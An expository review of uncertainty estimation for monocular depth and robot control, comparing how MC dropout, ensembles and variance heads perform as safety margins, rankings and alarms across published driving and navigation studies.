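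In *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, Kim and Huang (2026) measured how large the errors are relative to the predicted standard deviations. They tested 17 uncertainty estimates on road scenes from KITTI, using published depth networks and others they trained themselves. Most of the networks had learned depth by reconstructing images from other viewpoints, without any measured distances. This kind of training never compares the predicted uncertainty with a depth error, so it does not set the scale of that uncertainty.

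Every estimate had the wrong scale. The errors ranged from 0.6 to 6 times the size they should have been for the predicted uncertainty. If the errors are Gaussian, these ratios correspond to the following coverage for nominal 95% intervals:

| Error relative to predicted uncertainty | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (the widest intervals) | 99.9% |
| 1.94 (a published network called MonoProb) | 69% |
| 3 (MonoProb at the shortest distances) | 49% |
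| 6 (the narrowest intervals) | 26% |

Researchers can overlook such errors because the usual score for depth uncertainty measures only ranking. To compute it, they remove the pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty first and track how quickly the average error falls. Halving every standard deviation leaves the order of the pixels, and therefore the score, unchanged. A car that uses the halved deviations in its safety margin would keep half the margin it needs, even if the network's score is excellent.

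These results support recalibration but also show the limits of a single factor. Kim and Huang fitted a factor of 2.15 for MonoProb on labelled images. At the shortest distances, where the error was more than three times the predicted uncertainty, the error is still at least 1.4 times the rescaled uncertainty. The 95% intervals would then contain at most about 84% of the true distances in the range where a car has the least time to brake. The factor also depends on the data. When Kim and Huang reused a factor from KITTI on recordings from another collection, MonoProb's errors were still 1.4 times too large for its intervals.

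Their own method, MonoCal, combines disagreement with recalibration. They retrain the network's uncertainty output to predict how far its depth differs from that of a second network with a different architecture. They then multiply the result by a single factor, which they measure with a stereo camera instead of labelled distances. This brought the ratio at the shortest distances to 0.96. The factor is needed because the two networks agreed with each other more than either agreed with the laser measurements, so disagreement alone would have given intervals that were too narrow, as in the crash simulation.

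All of these ratios may be too favourable for a car on the road. Kim and Huang rescaled the predicted depths in each test image so that their median matched that of the true distances, as is usual for such networks. This removes any error that makes the whole scene look too near or too far, but a car without another distance sensor cannot correct its predictions this way.

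## Do the intervals widen on unfamiliar inputs?

An uncertainty estimate can increase on an unfamiliar input and still be far too small. Suppose a network predicts distances to ordinary cars with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. For a fire truck, it predicts a gap of 18 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, but the true gap is 9 m. The standard deviation has tripled, which may be enough to trigger an alarm. But the one-sided 95% lower bound is 15.5 m, so a controller that relies on it still overestimates the gap by 6.5 m.

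There is fairly good evidence that disagreement among ensemble members or dropout samples often works as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, which only requires the uncertainty to be clearly higher on those inputs than on familiar ones. The evidence that it makes a safety margin wide enough is much weaker, and several tests contradict that claim, because the uncertainty would have to grow as fast as the error.

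### From synthetic to real roads

In 2020, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön tested ensembles and dropout on depth completion in an early large comparison, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. In this task, a laser scanner measures the distance at about 4% of the pixels in a camera image, and a network estimates the rest. They trained every network on 18,930 computer-generated examples from Virtual KITTI, which shows the same drives in ten kinds of weather and light, and tested the networks on 1,000 real images from KITTI.

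Every network had a variance head, and the number of ensemble members or dropout passes ranged from 1 to 32. With one member or one pass, the uncertainty estimate comes from the variance head alone. Ensembles were consistently better than dropout at ranking pixels by error, although both methods improved at a similar rate with more members or passes. Calibration improved as the ensemble grew but got steadily worse with more dropout passes.

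The result for dropout may be less dangerous than it looks. Extra passes widen the intervals by adding the spread of the predictions to the learned variance. They also steady the average prediction, so the intervals become more likely to contain the true distance. If calibration still gets worse, the intervals are probably too wide. This could happen because the spread is counted twice. Dropout is also active during training, so the variance head learns an error that already includes the random effect of the masks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 m and the masks add a spread of 0.6 m, the head learns 1.0 m. Adding the spread again gives 1.17 m, although the averaged prediction is typically off by 0.8 m. A car with this estimator would slow down too often but would not follow too closely.

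Gustafsson and colleagues repeated each experiment to measure how much the results varied. According to the appendix to their paper, they trained 33 networks for the ensembles and 16 with dropout. The variation for the largest ensembles is less informative, because any two ensembles of 32 drawn from the same 33 networks share at least 31.

They concluded that ensembles should be the standard choice, but acknowledged that careful tuning might close the gap on particular tasks. Dropout has many settings to tune. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) tested six placements of the dropout layers in a network that estimates depth from one image, and the results varied significantly. Ensembles still had better calibration and error ranking than all six.

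The change from synthetic to real images is a useful test, but it is mild in one respect because the network receives laser measurements of the true distance at some pixels, which a car with only a camera would not have. The scores also cover only the real images, so they show how well the uncertainty matched the errors there but not how much it rose from the synthetic images.

### Fog and rain

In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues compared dropout, sub-ensembles and full ensembles on a network that labels the objects in a street scene and estimates depth at the same time. The full ensemble had ten members, the sub-ensemble had ten output branches on one shared image encoder, and dropout used ten passes. Every version also predicted a variance for the depth.

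They called a depth prediction accurate if it differed from the true distance by a factor of less than 1.25, and uncertain if its uncertainty was above the average for that image. On ordinary images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, the results for depth were:

| Method | Root mean square error | Inaccurate pixels marked uncertain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a variance head | 7.54 | 47.2% | 22 ms |
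| MC dropout, rate 20% | 7.37 | 52.3% | 202 ms |
| MC dropout, rate 50% | 8.32 | 55.8% | 204 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 7.44 | 46.3% | 212 ms |
| Full ensemble | 7.16 | 49.3% | 743 ms |

Dropout marked the most errors as uncertain, but the full ensemble made the most accurate predictions. In a version of the network that estimated only depth, a 50% dropout rate nearly tripled the error, from 7.45 to 21.6.

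For fog and rain, Landgraf and colleagues compared only the single network and the full ensemble. They did not train either on bad weather:

| Images | Method | Root mean square error | Pixels marked certain that were accurate | Inaccurate pixels marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | One network | 7.54 | 74.5% | 47.2% |
| Clear | Ensemble | 7.16 | 76.3% | 49.3% |
| Densest fog | One network | 9.84 | 69.7% | 46.7% |
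| Densest fog | Ensemble | 9.21 | 73.8% | 51.7% |
| Heaviest rain | One network | 8.85 | 75.1% | 53.4% |
| Heaviest rain | Ensemble | 8.29 | 76.7% | 53.5% |

The ensemble's advantage in flagging errors grew from 2 to 5 percentage points in fog but almost disappeared in rain. Even in the best case, the ensemble classified nearly half of its inaccurate pixels as certain.

These scores cannot show whether the uncertainty rose, because each image has its own threshold. The choice of threshold also affects the scores more than the choice of estimator does. When Landgraf and colleagues used the median instead of the mean as the threshold on clear images, the share of errors marked uncertain rose to 83.2% for the single network and 83.4% for the ensemble. However, the median always marks about half of the image as uncertain.

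The definition of an accurate pixel is also loose for a controller. A prediction of 18 m counts as accurate if the true distance is 14.5 m, but that 3.5 m error would exceed a 3 m margin.

### Uncertainty that rises too little

Van Loon's *Not Just Seeing, Understanding What's Uncertain*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis, gives a small example of uncertainty rising by less than the error. Van Loon trained three networks with variance heads on real image pairs from two cameras and tested the ensemble on synthetic street scenes. The average error rose from 0.47 m to 8.3 m. The thesis shows one familiar scene and one unfamiliar, rainy scene in detail. Between the two, the networks' disagreement grew about 12-fold and the learned noise about tenfold, but the error grew 38-fold. Intervals rescaled to fit the familiar scene would have been three to four times too narrow in the rainy one.

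Intervals based only on disagreement had a calibration error of about 0.40 across the synthetic test set, compared with 0.32 on familiar images. Intervals of almost zero width would score about 0.41 on this measure, so the ensemble's intervals contained very few of the true distances. Dropout did no better. This was partly because the networks had not been trained on distances above 80 m, while the synthetic scenes reached 500 m. When van Loon left out the distances beyond the trained range, the ensemble's average error was still 5.2 m.

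*Deeply Uncertain* (2020) found the same pattern in a simple physics problem, in which networks estimated the strength of gravity from measurements of a pendulum. When gravity was stronger than in any training example, every method predicted values near the top of the training range and never above it. The epistemic uncertainty from concrete dropout stayed very small for most test points, even far from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty rose but still severely underestimated the errors. The researchers also changed the length of the pendulum while keeping gravity within the training range. Every method's intervals were again too narrow far enough from the training data.

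Sudhakar and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly for depth estimation with a single camera. The ensemble that had clearly outperformed dropout on unfamiliar rooms was trained only on indoor images. They also tested it on images of forests and cities and on recordings from a car. Almost none of its predictions there were within 25% of the true distance, but its estimated uncertainty remained comparatively low.

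They explain this by the range of the predictions. If the members' predictions lie within 1 m of each other, their standard deviation can be at most 0.5 m. A two-sided 95% interval based on disagreement then extends less than 1 m in each direction, while the error may be tens of metres. Disagreement can never indicate an error much larger than the differences between the members' predictions. A variance head could in principle add the missing width, but these heads had not been trained on outdoor scenes and so had not learned how large the errors would be there.

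In these examples, the networks mostly underestimate the distance to far objects, which would make a car brake needlessly. Overestimating the distance to a near object is more dangerous. If a network trained only on gaps above 5 m is used when the car ahead is 2 m away, and its predictions stay within the trained range, it overestimates the gap by at least 3 m. All members of an ensemble may make the same error.

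### A car that stops for new obstacles

Lee, Zakharov and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control*, used the uncertainty purely as an alarm. Their car, AutoRally, is one-fifth the size of a normal car. A network learned to drive it from camera images by imitating a predictive controller. Because the network outputs driving commands, its uncertainty is about which command to give and not about a distance. The system works as follows:

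1. One network predicts where the car's future path runs through the camera image.
2. The software cuts out several windows along that path. The smallest window surrounds the farthest point and keeps its full resolution, while the software shrinks the larger ones to the same size.
3. A second network processes the windows 25 times with different dropout masks. It also has a variance head.
4. If the dropout variance exceeds a threshold, the car makes an emergency stop.

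Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 3 to 10 times the highest variance they had measured without new obstacles, depending on the number of passes. This is 1.7 to 3.2 times the corresponding standard deviation.

They made 100 test runs in a simulator with five different obstacles. On the real track they used three obstacles, with ten trials per obstacle for each of two systems. The other system was an earlier network from the same group, which also used dropout but processed the whole image at once. The distance left when the alarm went off was:

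| Obstacle | Earlier network | Network with windows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated 1 | 0.37–0.42 m | 4.28–9.22 m |
| Simulated 2 | 2.20–2.86 m | 4.81–6.25 m |
| Simulated 3 | 0 m | 6.80–7.83 m |
| Simulated 4 | 2.12–2.44 m | 7.62–8.33 m |
| Simulated 5 | 1.28–2.44 m | 6.55–8.17 m |
| Real 1 | 0–2.51 m | 10.58–14.96 m |
| Real 2 | 0–1.29 m | 6.91–14.63 m |
| Real 3 | 0–4.11 m | 6.17–13.25 m |

(The table gives ranges because two of the published averages for the network with windows are lower than the published minimum.)

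At 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop. The network with windows raised the alarm farther away than that for every obstacle in the table, but the earlier network's average alarm distance exceeded 2.5 m for only one of the eight. An alarm may therefore come too late for the car to stop. Both systems relied on dropout, so the longer distances are evidence for examining the path ahead at full resolution, but they don't show that one uncertainty estimator is better than another.

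In the same experiment, the dropout variance changed drastically when a new obstacle appeared in the car's path, but the learned noise did not. Lee and colleagues therefore used only the dropout variance for the alarm. They give no stopping distances for an alarm based on learned noise, so the size of the dropout variance's advantage is unknown. The difference between the two estimates agrees with Kendall and Gal's test, on indoor photographs, of a network trained on outdoor images.

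The alarm missed two objects, a beer can in the simulator and a detergent container on the real track, although the full-resolution window had captured both. Lee and colleagues suggest that these images were not different enough from the training data. They may be right, but a container on the track is an obstacle even if the network represents it much like the training images.

### Faulty sensors and uncooperative pedestrians

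In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) trained five networks to estimate the probability that a simulated robot would collide with a pedestrian in each of 11 possible directions. They trained each network on a different random sample of the data and ran it 20 times with dropout, which gave 100 predictions per step in 32 ms. The uncertainty score was the sum of the variances for the 11 directions.

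They trained the networks on pedestrians who cooperate to avoid collisions, then disturbed the observations in ways that the networks had never experienced:

| Observations | Uncertainty score | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 1 |
| Random noise added to position and speed | 0.820 | 2.3 times |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 3.8 times |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | 5.3 times |
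| Position hidden | 2.41 | 6.6 times |

These are averages over 20 sessions of 50 runs each, and the differences are large compared with the variation between sessions. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the highest possible score is about 2.75. With the position hidden, the predictions were therefore close to an even split between "certain collision" and "certainly safe", which is a very strong signal for detecting a failed sensor.

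Lütjens and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which they trained networks only on obstacles to the robot's right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, the uncertainty rose for movements towards it, so a planner could still choose a direction with low uncertainty.

But when pedestrians stopped cooperating, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. This case resembles an unfamiliar vehicle more than a broken sensor does, because each observation looks normal and only the behaviour is new. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout may be overconfident. The study tested neither the five networks without dropout nor dropout on a single network, so it cannot separate these explanations or show which source of disagreement produced the successful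 detections.

### Errors that every member shares

A standard identity shows why disagreement can detect many unfamiliar inputs and still miss some of the worst errors. If M members predict distances μᵢ with mean μ, and the true distance is y, then

(1/M)·Σ (μᵢ − y)² = (μ − y)² + (1/M)·Σ (μᵢ − μ)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which the controller can calculate without knowing the true distance. The term (μ − y)² is the error that remains after averaging, and the members' predictions alone cannot reveal it. Three examples show how differently the two terms can behave:

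| Input | Members' predictions | True distance | Error of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1, 18.2 m | 18.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.14 m |
| Truck | 15, 17, 18, 19, 21 m | 16 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Small trailer | 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1, 18.2 m | 9 m | 9 m | 0.14 m |

The ensemble members use different cues to estimate the truck's distance, so their predictions differ and an alarm based on disagreement detects the problem. For the trailer, they all rely on its height, which is misleading, so their predictions agree and the alarm doesn't go off.

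An average rise in disagreement can hide unfamiliar inputs whose intervals stay narrow. Suppose that disagreement rises from 0.14 m to 2 m for 80 out of 100 unfamiliar vehicles and stays at 0.14 m for the other 20. The average rises almost 12-fold, which suggests excellent detection, but one unfamiliar vehicle in five still gets the same narrow interval as an ordinary car. The detection results of Lütjens and colleagues are averages of this kind. The objects that AutoRally missed and the uncooperative pedestrians show that whole types of input can go undetected.

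Larger ensembles can also share errors. In the crash simulation, nine of ten networks gave the same wrong answer in two test runs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow intervals even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It concludes that engineers have to check by experiment whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

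Whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs may depend on the network's architecture as much as on the uncertainty method. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compared dropout with stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers of the network. The tests moved object detectors from photographs to more abstract images, such as tattoos. Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 76% and its uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx's accuracy fell by 69%, but its uncertainty barely changed. Dropout and stochastic depth gave similar results. An engineer who had tested dropout only on Faster R-CNN would therefore have trusted it too much on RT-DETRx.

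Comparing predictions from different viewpoints can catch some errors that ensemble members share. In Sudhakar and colleagues' tests on the 100 unfamiliar indoor sequences, adding this comparison to the full ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood from 1.33 to 0.72. On a miniature car with a single network, the method also raised the uncertainty for a stack of cubes where the variance head had predicted little uncertainty. The improvement came mainly from correcting overconfident predictions, but some accurate predictions received wider intervals than they needed.

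Comparing successive views can reveal the error when the trailer is parked. If it is 9 m ahead, the network estimates 18 m. After the car has rolled forward 3 m, the true distance is 6 m and the network estimates 12 m. The first estimate places the trailer 18 m from the starting point and the second places it 15 m away, so the software can detect the contradiction. But if the trailer is moving and the car follows it at a constant distance of 9 m, every image gives an estimate of 18 m. The ensemble members agree, as do the successive views, and the car then closes in on a trailer that is only half as far away as its controller calculates.

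## Does the choice of estimator change how often robots collide?

The choice can matter, but the safest estimator varied between experiments. In one simulation, a robot using Monte Carlo dropout failed nine times as often as one using an anchored ensemble. In another, dropout prevented more collisions than an ensemble did. In a third, swapping estimators made almost no difference, while moving the threshold for handing over control changed the collision rate fivefold. The robots used uncertainty in different ways, which probably explains part of the variation. None used it to correct a distance predicted from an image.

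### Learning from gentle crashes

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, taught a drone and a model car to avoid obstacles by letting them crash slowly at first. A network receives a camera image and a planned series of commands, and predicts the probability of a collision. The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed, so that it tolerates a likely crash only if the crash would be slow. The probability it uses is

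P = L(m + λ·s), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the network's raw output, and let λ set how cautious the robot is. Suppose m is −3 and s is 2. The collision probability is then 4.7% with λ = 0 and 26.9% with λ = 1. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the collision cost of the same commands by 5.7, and the robot would have to fly 58% more slowly to bring the cost back to its original value.

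Kahn and colleagues computed s by training several networks on random samples of the data and running each with dropout. On the real car, this reduced crashes above 0.6 m/s by 13% at a similar driving speed, though they ran the full experiment only twice per setting. The real drone also crashed less, especially at high speed, but it took longer to learn to fly fast.

Any uncertainty estimate can reduce crashes if it is large enough to slow the robot everywhere. Kahn and colleagues tested for this by replacing λ·s with a constant in their drone simulation. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much slower. The uncertainty estimate gave a better balance of safety and speed, so it must have contained some information about where the danger was. But they always used separate networks and dropout together, so their results can't show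 which one supplied that information.

### Margin, ranking and alarm

A controller can use a standard deviation as a margin, a ranking or an alarm. For a margin, the controller subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the predicted distance, so its size in metres matters. For a ranking, the robot acts on the cases with the lowest uncertainty and leaves the rest to a fallback, such as waiting, so only the order matters. For an alarm, the robot changes its behaviour once the uncertainty passes a threshold, so the uncertainty has to rise clearly in dangerous situations but does not have to match the size of the error.

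Suppose two estimators both predict a gap of 18 m for three images, and the car needs 16.5 m. The second estimator's standard deviations are always half as large as the first's:

| Image | First estimator: deviation | First estimator: lower bound | Second estimator: deviation | Second estimator: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.4 m | 17.34 m | 0.2 m | 17.67 m |
| Dusk | 0.8 m | 16.68 m | 0.4 m | 17.34 m |
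| Rain | 1.6 m | 15.37 m | 0.8 m | 16.68 m |

If the car uses a margin, it slows down in the rain with the first estimator but not with the second. If it hands over the most uncertain third of images, it hands over the rainy image with either estimator. An alarm also works equally well with both, provided engineers set a separate threshold for each, such as 1.2 m for the first and 0.6 m for the second. With a shared threshold of 1 m, only the first estimator would trigger the alarm.

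Results from an experiment on one use can therefore fail to apply to another. Two estimators that rank cases identically may need very different margins, and an estimator that ranks ordinary errors well may not give higher uncertainty for an unfamiliar vehicle.

Kim and colleagues' barrier controller uses disagreement as an alarm and learned noise as a margin. They point out that after any alarm, the robot needs something safe to do next. Proving that a backup controller is safe can be as hard as constructing a valid barrier function, and they do not assume that such a controller is available.

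### A robot circling a couch

Ataei and Dhiman tested uncertainty as a safety margin in a simulation where a Husky, a four-wheeled robot, had to drive around a couch without hitting it or the walls. The robot was given all positions exactly and had to learn only how it responds to commands, so it retrained its networks every 20 steps on up to 10,000 recent observations. At each step, the controller chose a command for which the barrier condition would hold with a required probability. That probability sets z, the number of standard deviations in the margin.

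The robot drove 20 laps for each setting. The error rate is the number of failed steps divided by the number of steps on which a barrier condition was limiting the robot's commands. Without any allowance for uncertainty, it was 0.242. With the four estimators it was:

| Required probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple z | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| MC dropout | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
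| Anchored ensemble | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Two-stage error predictor | 0.217 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Error predictor and anchored ensemble (DADEE) | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

At a required probability of 0.9, the robot failed about nine times as often with dropout as with the anchored ensemble, and 12 times as often as with DADEE. Dropout's failure rate also stopped falling beyond a required probability of 0.6, although z grew fivefold between 0.6 and 0.9. This may be because the dropout passes gave nearly the same predictions on the steps that failed. The standard deviation would then be very small, and five times that would still be a small margin. This would fit Ataei and Dhiman's curve-fitting test, where the dropout spread shrank towards zero as data accumulated.

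The standard deviation cannot explain the differences in the first column, where the required probability is 0.5. At that value the published formula gives z = 0, so the controller ignores the standard deviation and follows the same rule as the controller that makes no allowance for uncertainty. Yet the error rate was 0.058 with the anchored ensemble and 0.242 without an allowance. That difference must come from better average predictions of the robot's motion, or from chance. Averaging several networks usually makes a prediction more accurate. The two-stage method, which gets its prediction from one network, had an error rate of 0.217, close to the rate without an allowance.

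For the anchored ensemble, about three quarters of the total improvement was already present at z = 0. The share was similar for dropout and slightly higher for DADEE, but only about a tenth for the error predictor. The effect of the margin itself shows up between the first and last columns:

| Estimator | Reduction in the error rate from z = 0 to z = 1.28 |
|---|---|
| MC dropout | 2.4-fold |
| Anchored ensemble | 14.5-fold |
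| Two-stage error predictor | 24-fold |
| DADEE | 15-fold |

By this measure, the error predictor's margin reduced failures the most, although the robot had fewer failures with the anchored ensemble. An engineer who already has an accurate motion model might therefore gain less from an ensemble than the error rates at 0.9 suggest. Dropout still did poorly, because its margin reduced failures far less than the others did.

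The small differences in the main table mean little. Error rates of 0.003 and 0.004 differ by one failed step in a thousand, and Ataei and Dhiman give no error bars. The anchored ensemble did better than DADEE at 0.6 and 0.7. Successive steps also depend on each other, so a single ten-step scrape along a wall may count as ten failures.

All four methods also met the requirement at 0.9, which allows the barrier condition to fail 10% of the time. Ataei and Dhiman describe even the dropout controller as conservative by a factor of three. Its uncertainty estimates may still have been too small, because a robot can approach slightly faster than the barrier condition allows without crashing while the obstacle is still some distance away.

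Ataei and Dhiman describe the DADEE robot as more conservative and say that it keeps away from the obstacle when its uncertainty is high, so some of its safety may come from driving a wider or slower route. They did not report lap times. They also did not test a fixed margin, like the constant that Kahn and colleagues tried, which would have helped to separate the effect of good uncertainty estimates from that of general caution.

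Ataei and Dhiman did not run two of the standard estimators on the robot, the plain ensemble and the jointly trained variance head, although both were part of the curve-fitting comparison. The anchored ensemble is not a good substitute for the plain one, because its anchors made it much better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. The robot test also did not include an ensemble whose members each have a variance head, the version Li and colleagues used for cruise control.

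### A robot among pedestrians

In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they used uncertainty as an alarm. Their simulated robot learned by trial and error to cross paths with one pedestrian. At each step, its network outputs a mean and a variance for both speed and change of heading. The researchers compared 20 dropout passes through one network with 20 separately trained networks.

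The alarm goes off when three conditions hold:

1. The proposed headings vary too much, or the network's internal features do.
2. A pedestrian is close.
3. The robot is not already moving away from that pedestrian.

The robot then stops following the learned policy and switches to a standard collision-avoidance algorithm that treats every pedestrian as 1.5 times their real size. Flögel and colleagues disturbed the robot in four ways and measured how many collisions the alarm prevented, compared with the same kind of robot without it:

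| Disturbance | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noise in the robot's movements | 6% | 0% |
| Faster pedestrians | 56% | 16% |
| More pedestrians | 81% | 59% |

Dropout did better in every row, most clearly with faster pedestrians. Both alarms were almost useless when the robot's movements were noisy. This makes sense because the noise affects the robot after it has chosen a command, so switching to another algorithm does not remove it.

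However, the two alarms differed in much more than the source of the spread. Flögel and colleagues set each method's thresholds by hand. The alarm for heading went off at a variance of 0.03 with dropout, but only at 0.08 with the ensemble. At a variance of 0.05, only the dropout robot would have switched to the cautious algorithm. They also calculated the feature scores with different formulas, because using the dropout formula for the ensemble would have required training all 20 networks together. The thresholds for those scores were 0.3 and 0.0033.

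Flögel and colleagues chose all these thresholds by studying how the uncertainty responded to the disturbances. The alarms were therefore partly tuned to the test, whereas a robot on the street would meet disturbances that nobody had analysed. The researchers acknowledge this drawback.

The dropout rate also changed, from 0.1 in training to 0.5 in testing. With fixed weights, this alone multiplies the variance from a single layer by nine. Engineers can offset a constant factor by moving the threshold, so the larger variance is not in itself an unfair advantage. But the ensemble had no comparable setting to adjust, and Flögel and colleagues found that choosing the right test-time rate was crucial for dropout to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

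For this robot, dropout at a rate of 0.5 reacted more strongly than the ensemble to unusual situations, even when each method's uncertainty was measured relative to its own level without disturbances. At the strongest observation noise, uncertainty about the heading was about five times that level with dropout and 1.4 times with the ensemble. When the pedestrians walked eight times as fast, it was 2.75 times that level with dropout and unchanged with the ensemble.

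This may not carry over to distance estimation, because a distance has only one true value and networks trained on similar images should mostly agree on it. When networks choose actions, more than one action can be right. One network may have learned to pass pedestrians on the left and another on the right. Both are safe, but the ensemble's disagreement is high even in an ordinary encounter, which makes an unusual one harder to notice. The ensemble's uncertainty was indeed always high in this experiment.

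The rule for closeness may have limited both alarms. In the published formula, a pedestrian counts as close if

distance + 0.5·(relative speed) < 0.9

Under the printed formula, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, a pedestrian with a relative speed of 0.2 m/s counts as close within 0.8 m, but one at 1.5 m/s only within 0.15 m. Above 1.8 m/s the alarm could never go off. If the software used this formula as printed, it delayed the alarm when the robot had the least time to react, which could explain part of the poor result for faster pedestrians.

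Flögel and colleagues don't report two measurements that would make the comparison much more informative. The first is how often each alarm went off, since more frequent alarms give the cautious algorithm more chances to prevent a collision. The second is how often a robot collides if it switches to the cautious algorithm whenever a pedestrian is close, whatever its uncertainty. If that robot avoided just as many collisions, the uncertainty estimate would have added nothing.

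Their training results show a larger effect, unrelated to the alarm. In a separate test with people crossing a circle, they trained 15 policies with a variance output and another 15 with both a variance output and dropout. The policies trained without dropout collided in 8.7% of runs and ran out of time in another 32.4%. Those trained with dropout collided in 0.8% of runs and almost never ran out of time. As with the Husky, part of the benefit of an uncertainty method came from better decisions rather than from the uncertainty estimate.

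### Acting or deferring

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, used uncertainty to rank predictions and found that the choice of estimator hardly mattered. Their networks recognise what a person is doing from video or wearable sensors. The robot acts on the prediction if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise defers to a fallback.

One study compared seven uncertainty scores. Four came directly from the class probabilities of a single network, two from 30 dropout passes, and one from an ensemble of three networks. The main tests used EGO4D, a collection of first-person videos, on which the network recognised seven activities with 63.5% accuracy. When the robot acted on the same share of cases under every score, each score led to the same decision as the simplest one at least 97.8% of the time.

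That is a high level of agreement, since two unrelated rankings would agree on only 52% of decisions if the robot acted on 40% of cases. This agreement also limits how much the choice of estimator can affect safety. At most 22 of 1,000 decisions differ, so with each score the robot acts on up to 11 cases where it would defer with the other. Even if all 11 of one score's extra cases led to collisions and none of the other's did, the collision rates would differ by 1.1 percentage points.

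The threshold affected the collision rate much more than the choice of uncertainty score did. Gaus and colleagues simulated a robot that has to go left, straight on or right through a narrow passage. When they loosened the threshold so that the robot acted on more of its predictions, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. When they compared four scores at the same level of autonomy, about 40%, the collision rates were nearly identical. The comparison left out the ensemble, and three of the four scores came from the same class probabilities, while the fourth came from dropout.

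The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Gaus and colleagues calculate the expected cost as

(cost of an error)·(error rate when acting)·(share acted on) + (cost of deferring)·(share deferred)

On EGO4D, 36.5% of all predictions were wrong, compared with 19.9% of the most confident tenth. Suppose each deferral carries a penalty of 1 and each error a penalty of 2. The average penalty per case is then 0.73 for always acting and 0.94 for acting on the most confident tenth and deferring the rest. If the penalty for an error is 10, the averages are 3.65 and 1.10. The second policy is better than the first once the penalty for an error is more than 2.6 times the penalty for a deferral. Changing the estimator would barely affect this calculation.

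When the simulated robot's fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting, costs and collisions rose substantially, but the comparison between the scores stayed much the same.

We can learn little about safety margins in metres from these results. Gaus and colleagues set a separate threshold for each score so that the robot always acted on the same share of cases. This removes any difference in scale between the scores, which is sensible for a test of ranking. But the two estimators in the table of three images would agree on every decision in such a test, even though only one of them makes the car slow down in the rain.

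Classifiers also have the advantage that their output probabilities provide an uncertainty score without any extra work. A distance network without a variance head outputs only a distance, such as 18 m, so engineers who conclude from this study that a simple score is good enough would have no such score.

The link between predictions and movements was artificial too. The software numbered the seven activities from 0 to 6, divided the predicted activity's number by three and used the remainder to choose the manoeuvre. Activities 0, 3 and 6 all meant "left", so confusing activity 0 with activity 3 had no effect, while confusing it with activity 1 could cause a collision. Gaus and colleagues describe this as a controlled model of consequences and do not claim that it replaces a test on a physical robot.

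The agreement holds for familiar data and fairly accurate networks. To find out how accurate a network has to be, Gaus and colleagues trained one on smaller parts of the data. Its uncertainty no longer ranked errors reliably below about 58% accuracy on EGO4D, and below about 33% and 70% on two other data sets.

They also left some activities out of training and tested whether the uncertainty scores could detect them. On EGO4D, the simplest score did worse than guessing. The network's average confidence was higher for unfamiliar activities (73.8%) than for familiar ones (66.3%), probably because the new activities resembled ones in its training data. So the score was useful for ranking ordinary errors but not for detecting new situations. Separately trained networks are also most likely to differ from a single network on unfamiliar inputs, so agreement on familiar data is weak evidence that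 an ensemble is unnecessary.

### Uncertainty about the path or about the gap

In road traffic, what the car measures uncertainty about may matter more than which estimator it uses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several collision alarms for planners that turn camera images directly into a path for the next three seconds. A plan counted as a collision if it would bring the car within 1 m of another road user. By that definition, 8% of the plans from UniAD, one of the planners, were collisions.

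A good alarm gives colliding plans higher scores than safe ones. The measure below is the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen pair of plans, and guessing would give 50%. These are results for UniAD on real recordings:

| Alarm score | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| Spread of the path's endpoint, MC dropout | 64% |
| Spread of the path's endpoint, five networks | 60% |
| Lower bound on the clearance, five networks | 78% |
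| Predicted overlap with a road user, one network | 79% |
| Share of five networks that predict an overlap | 82% |
| Monitor trained to recognise colliding plans | 90% |

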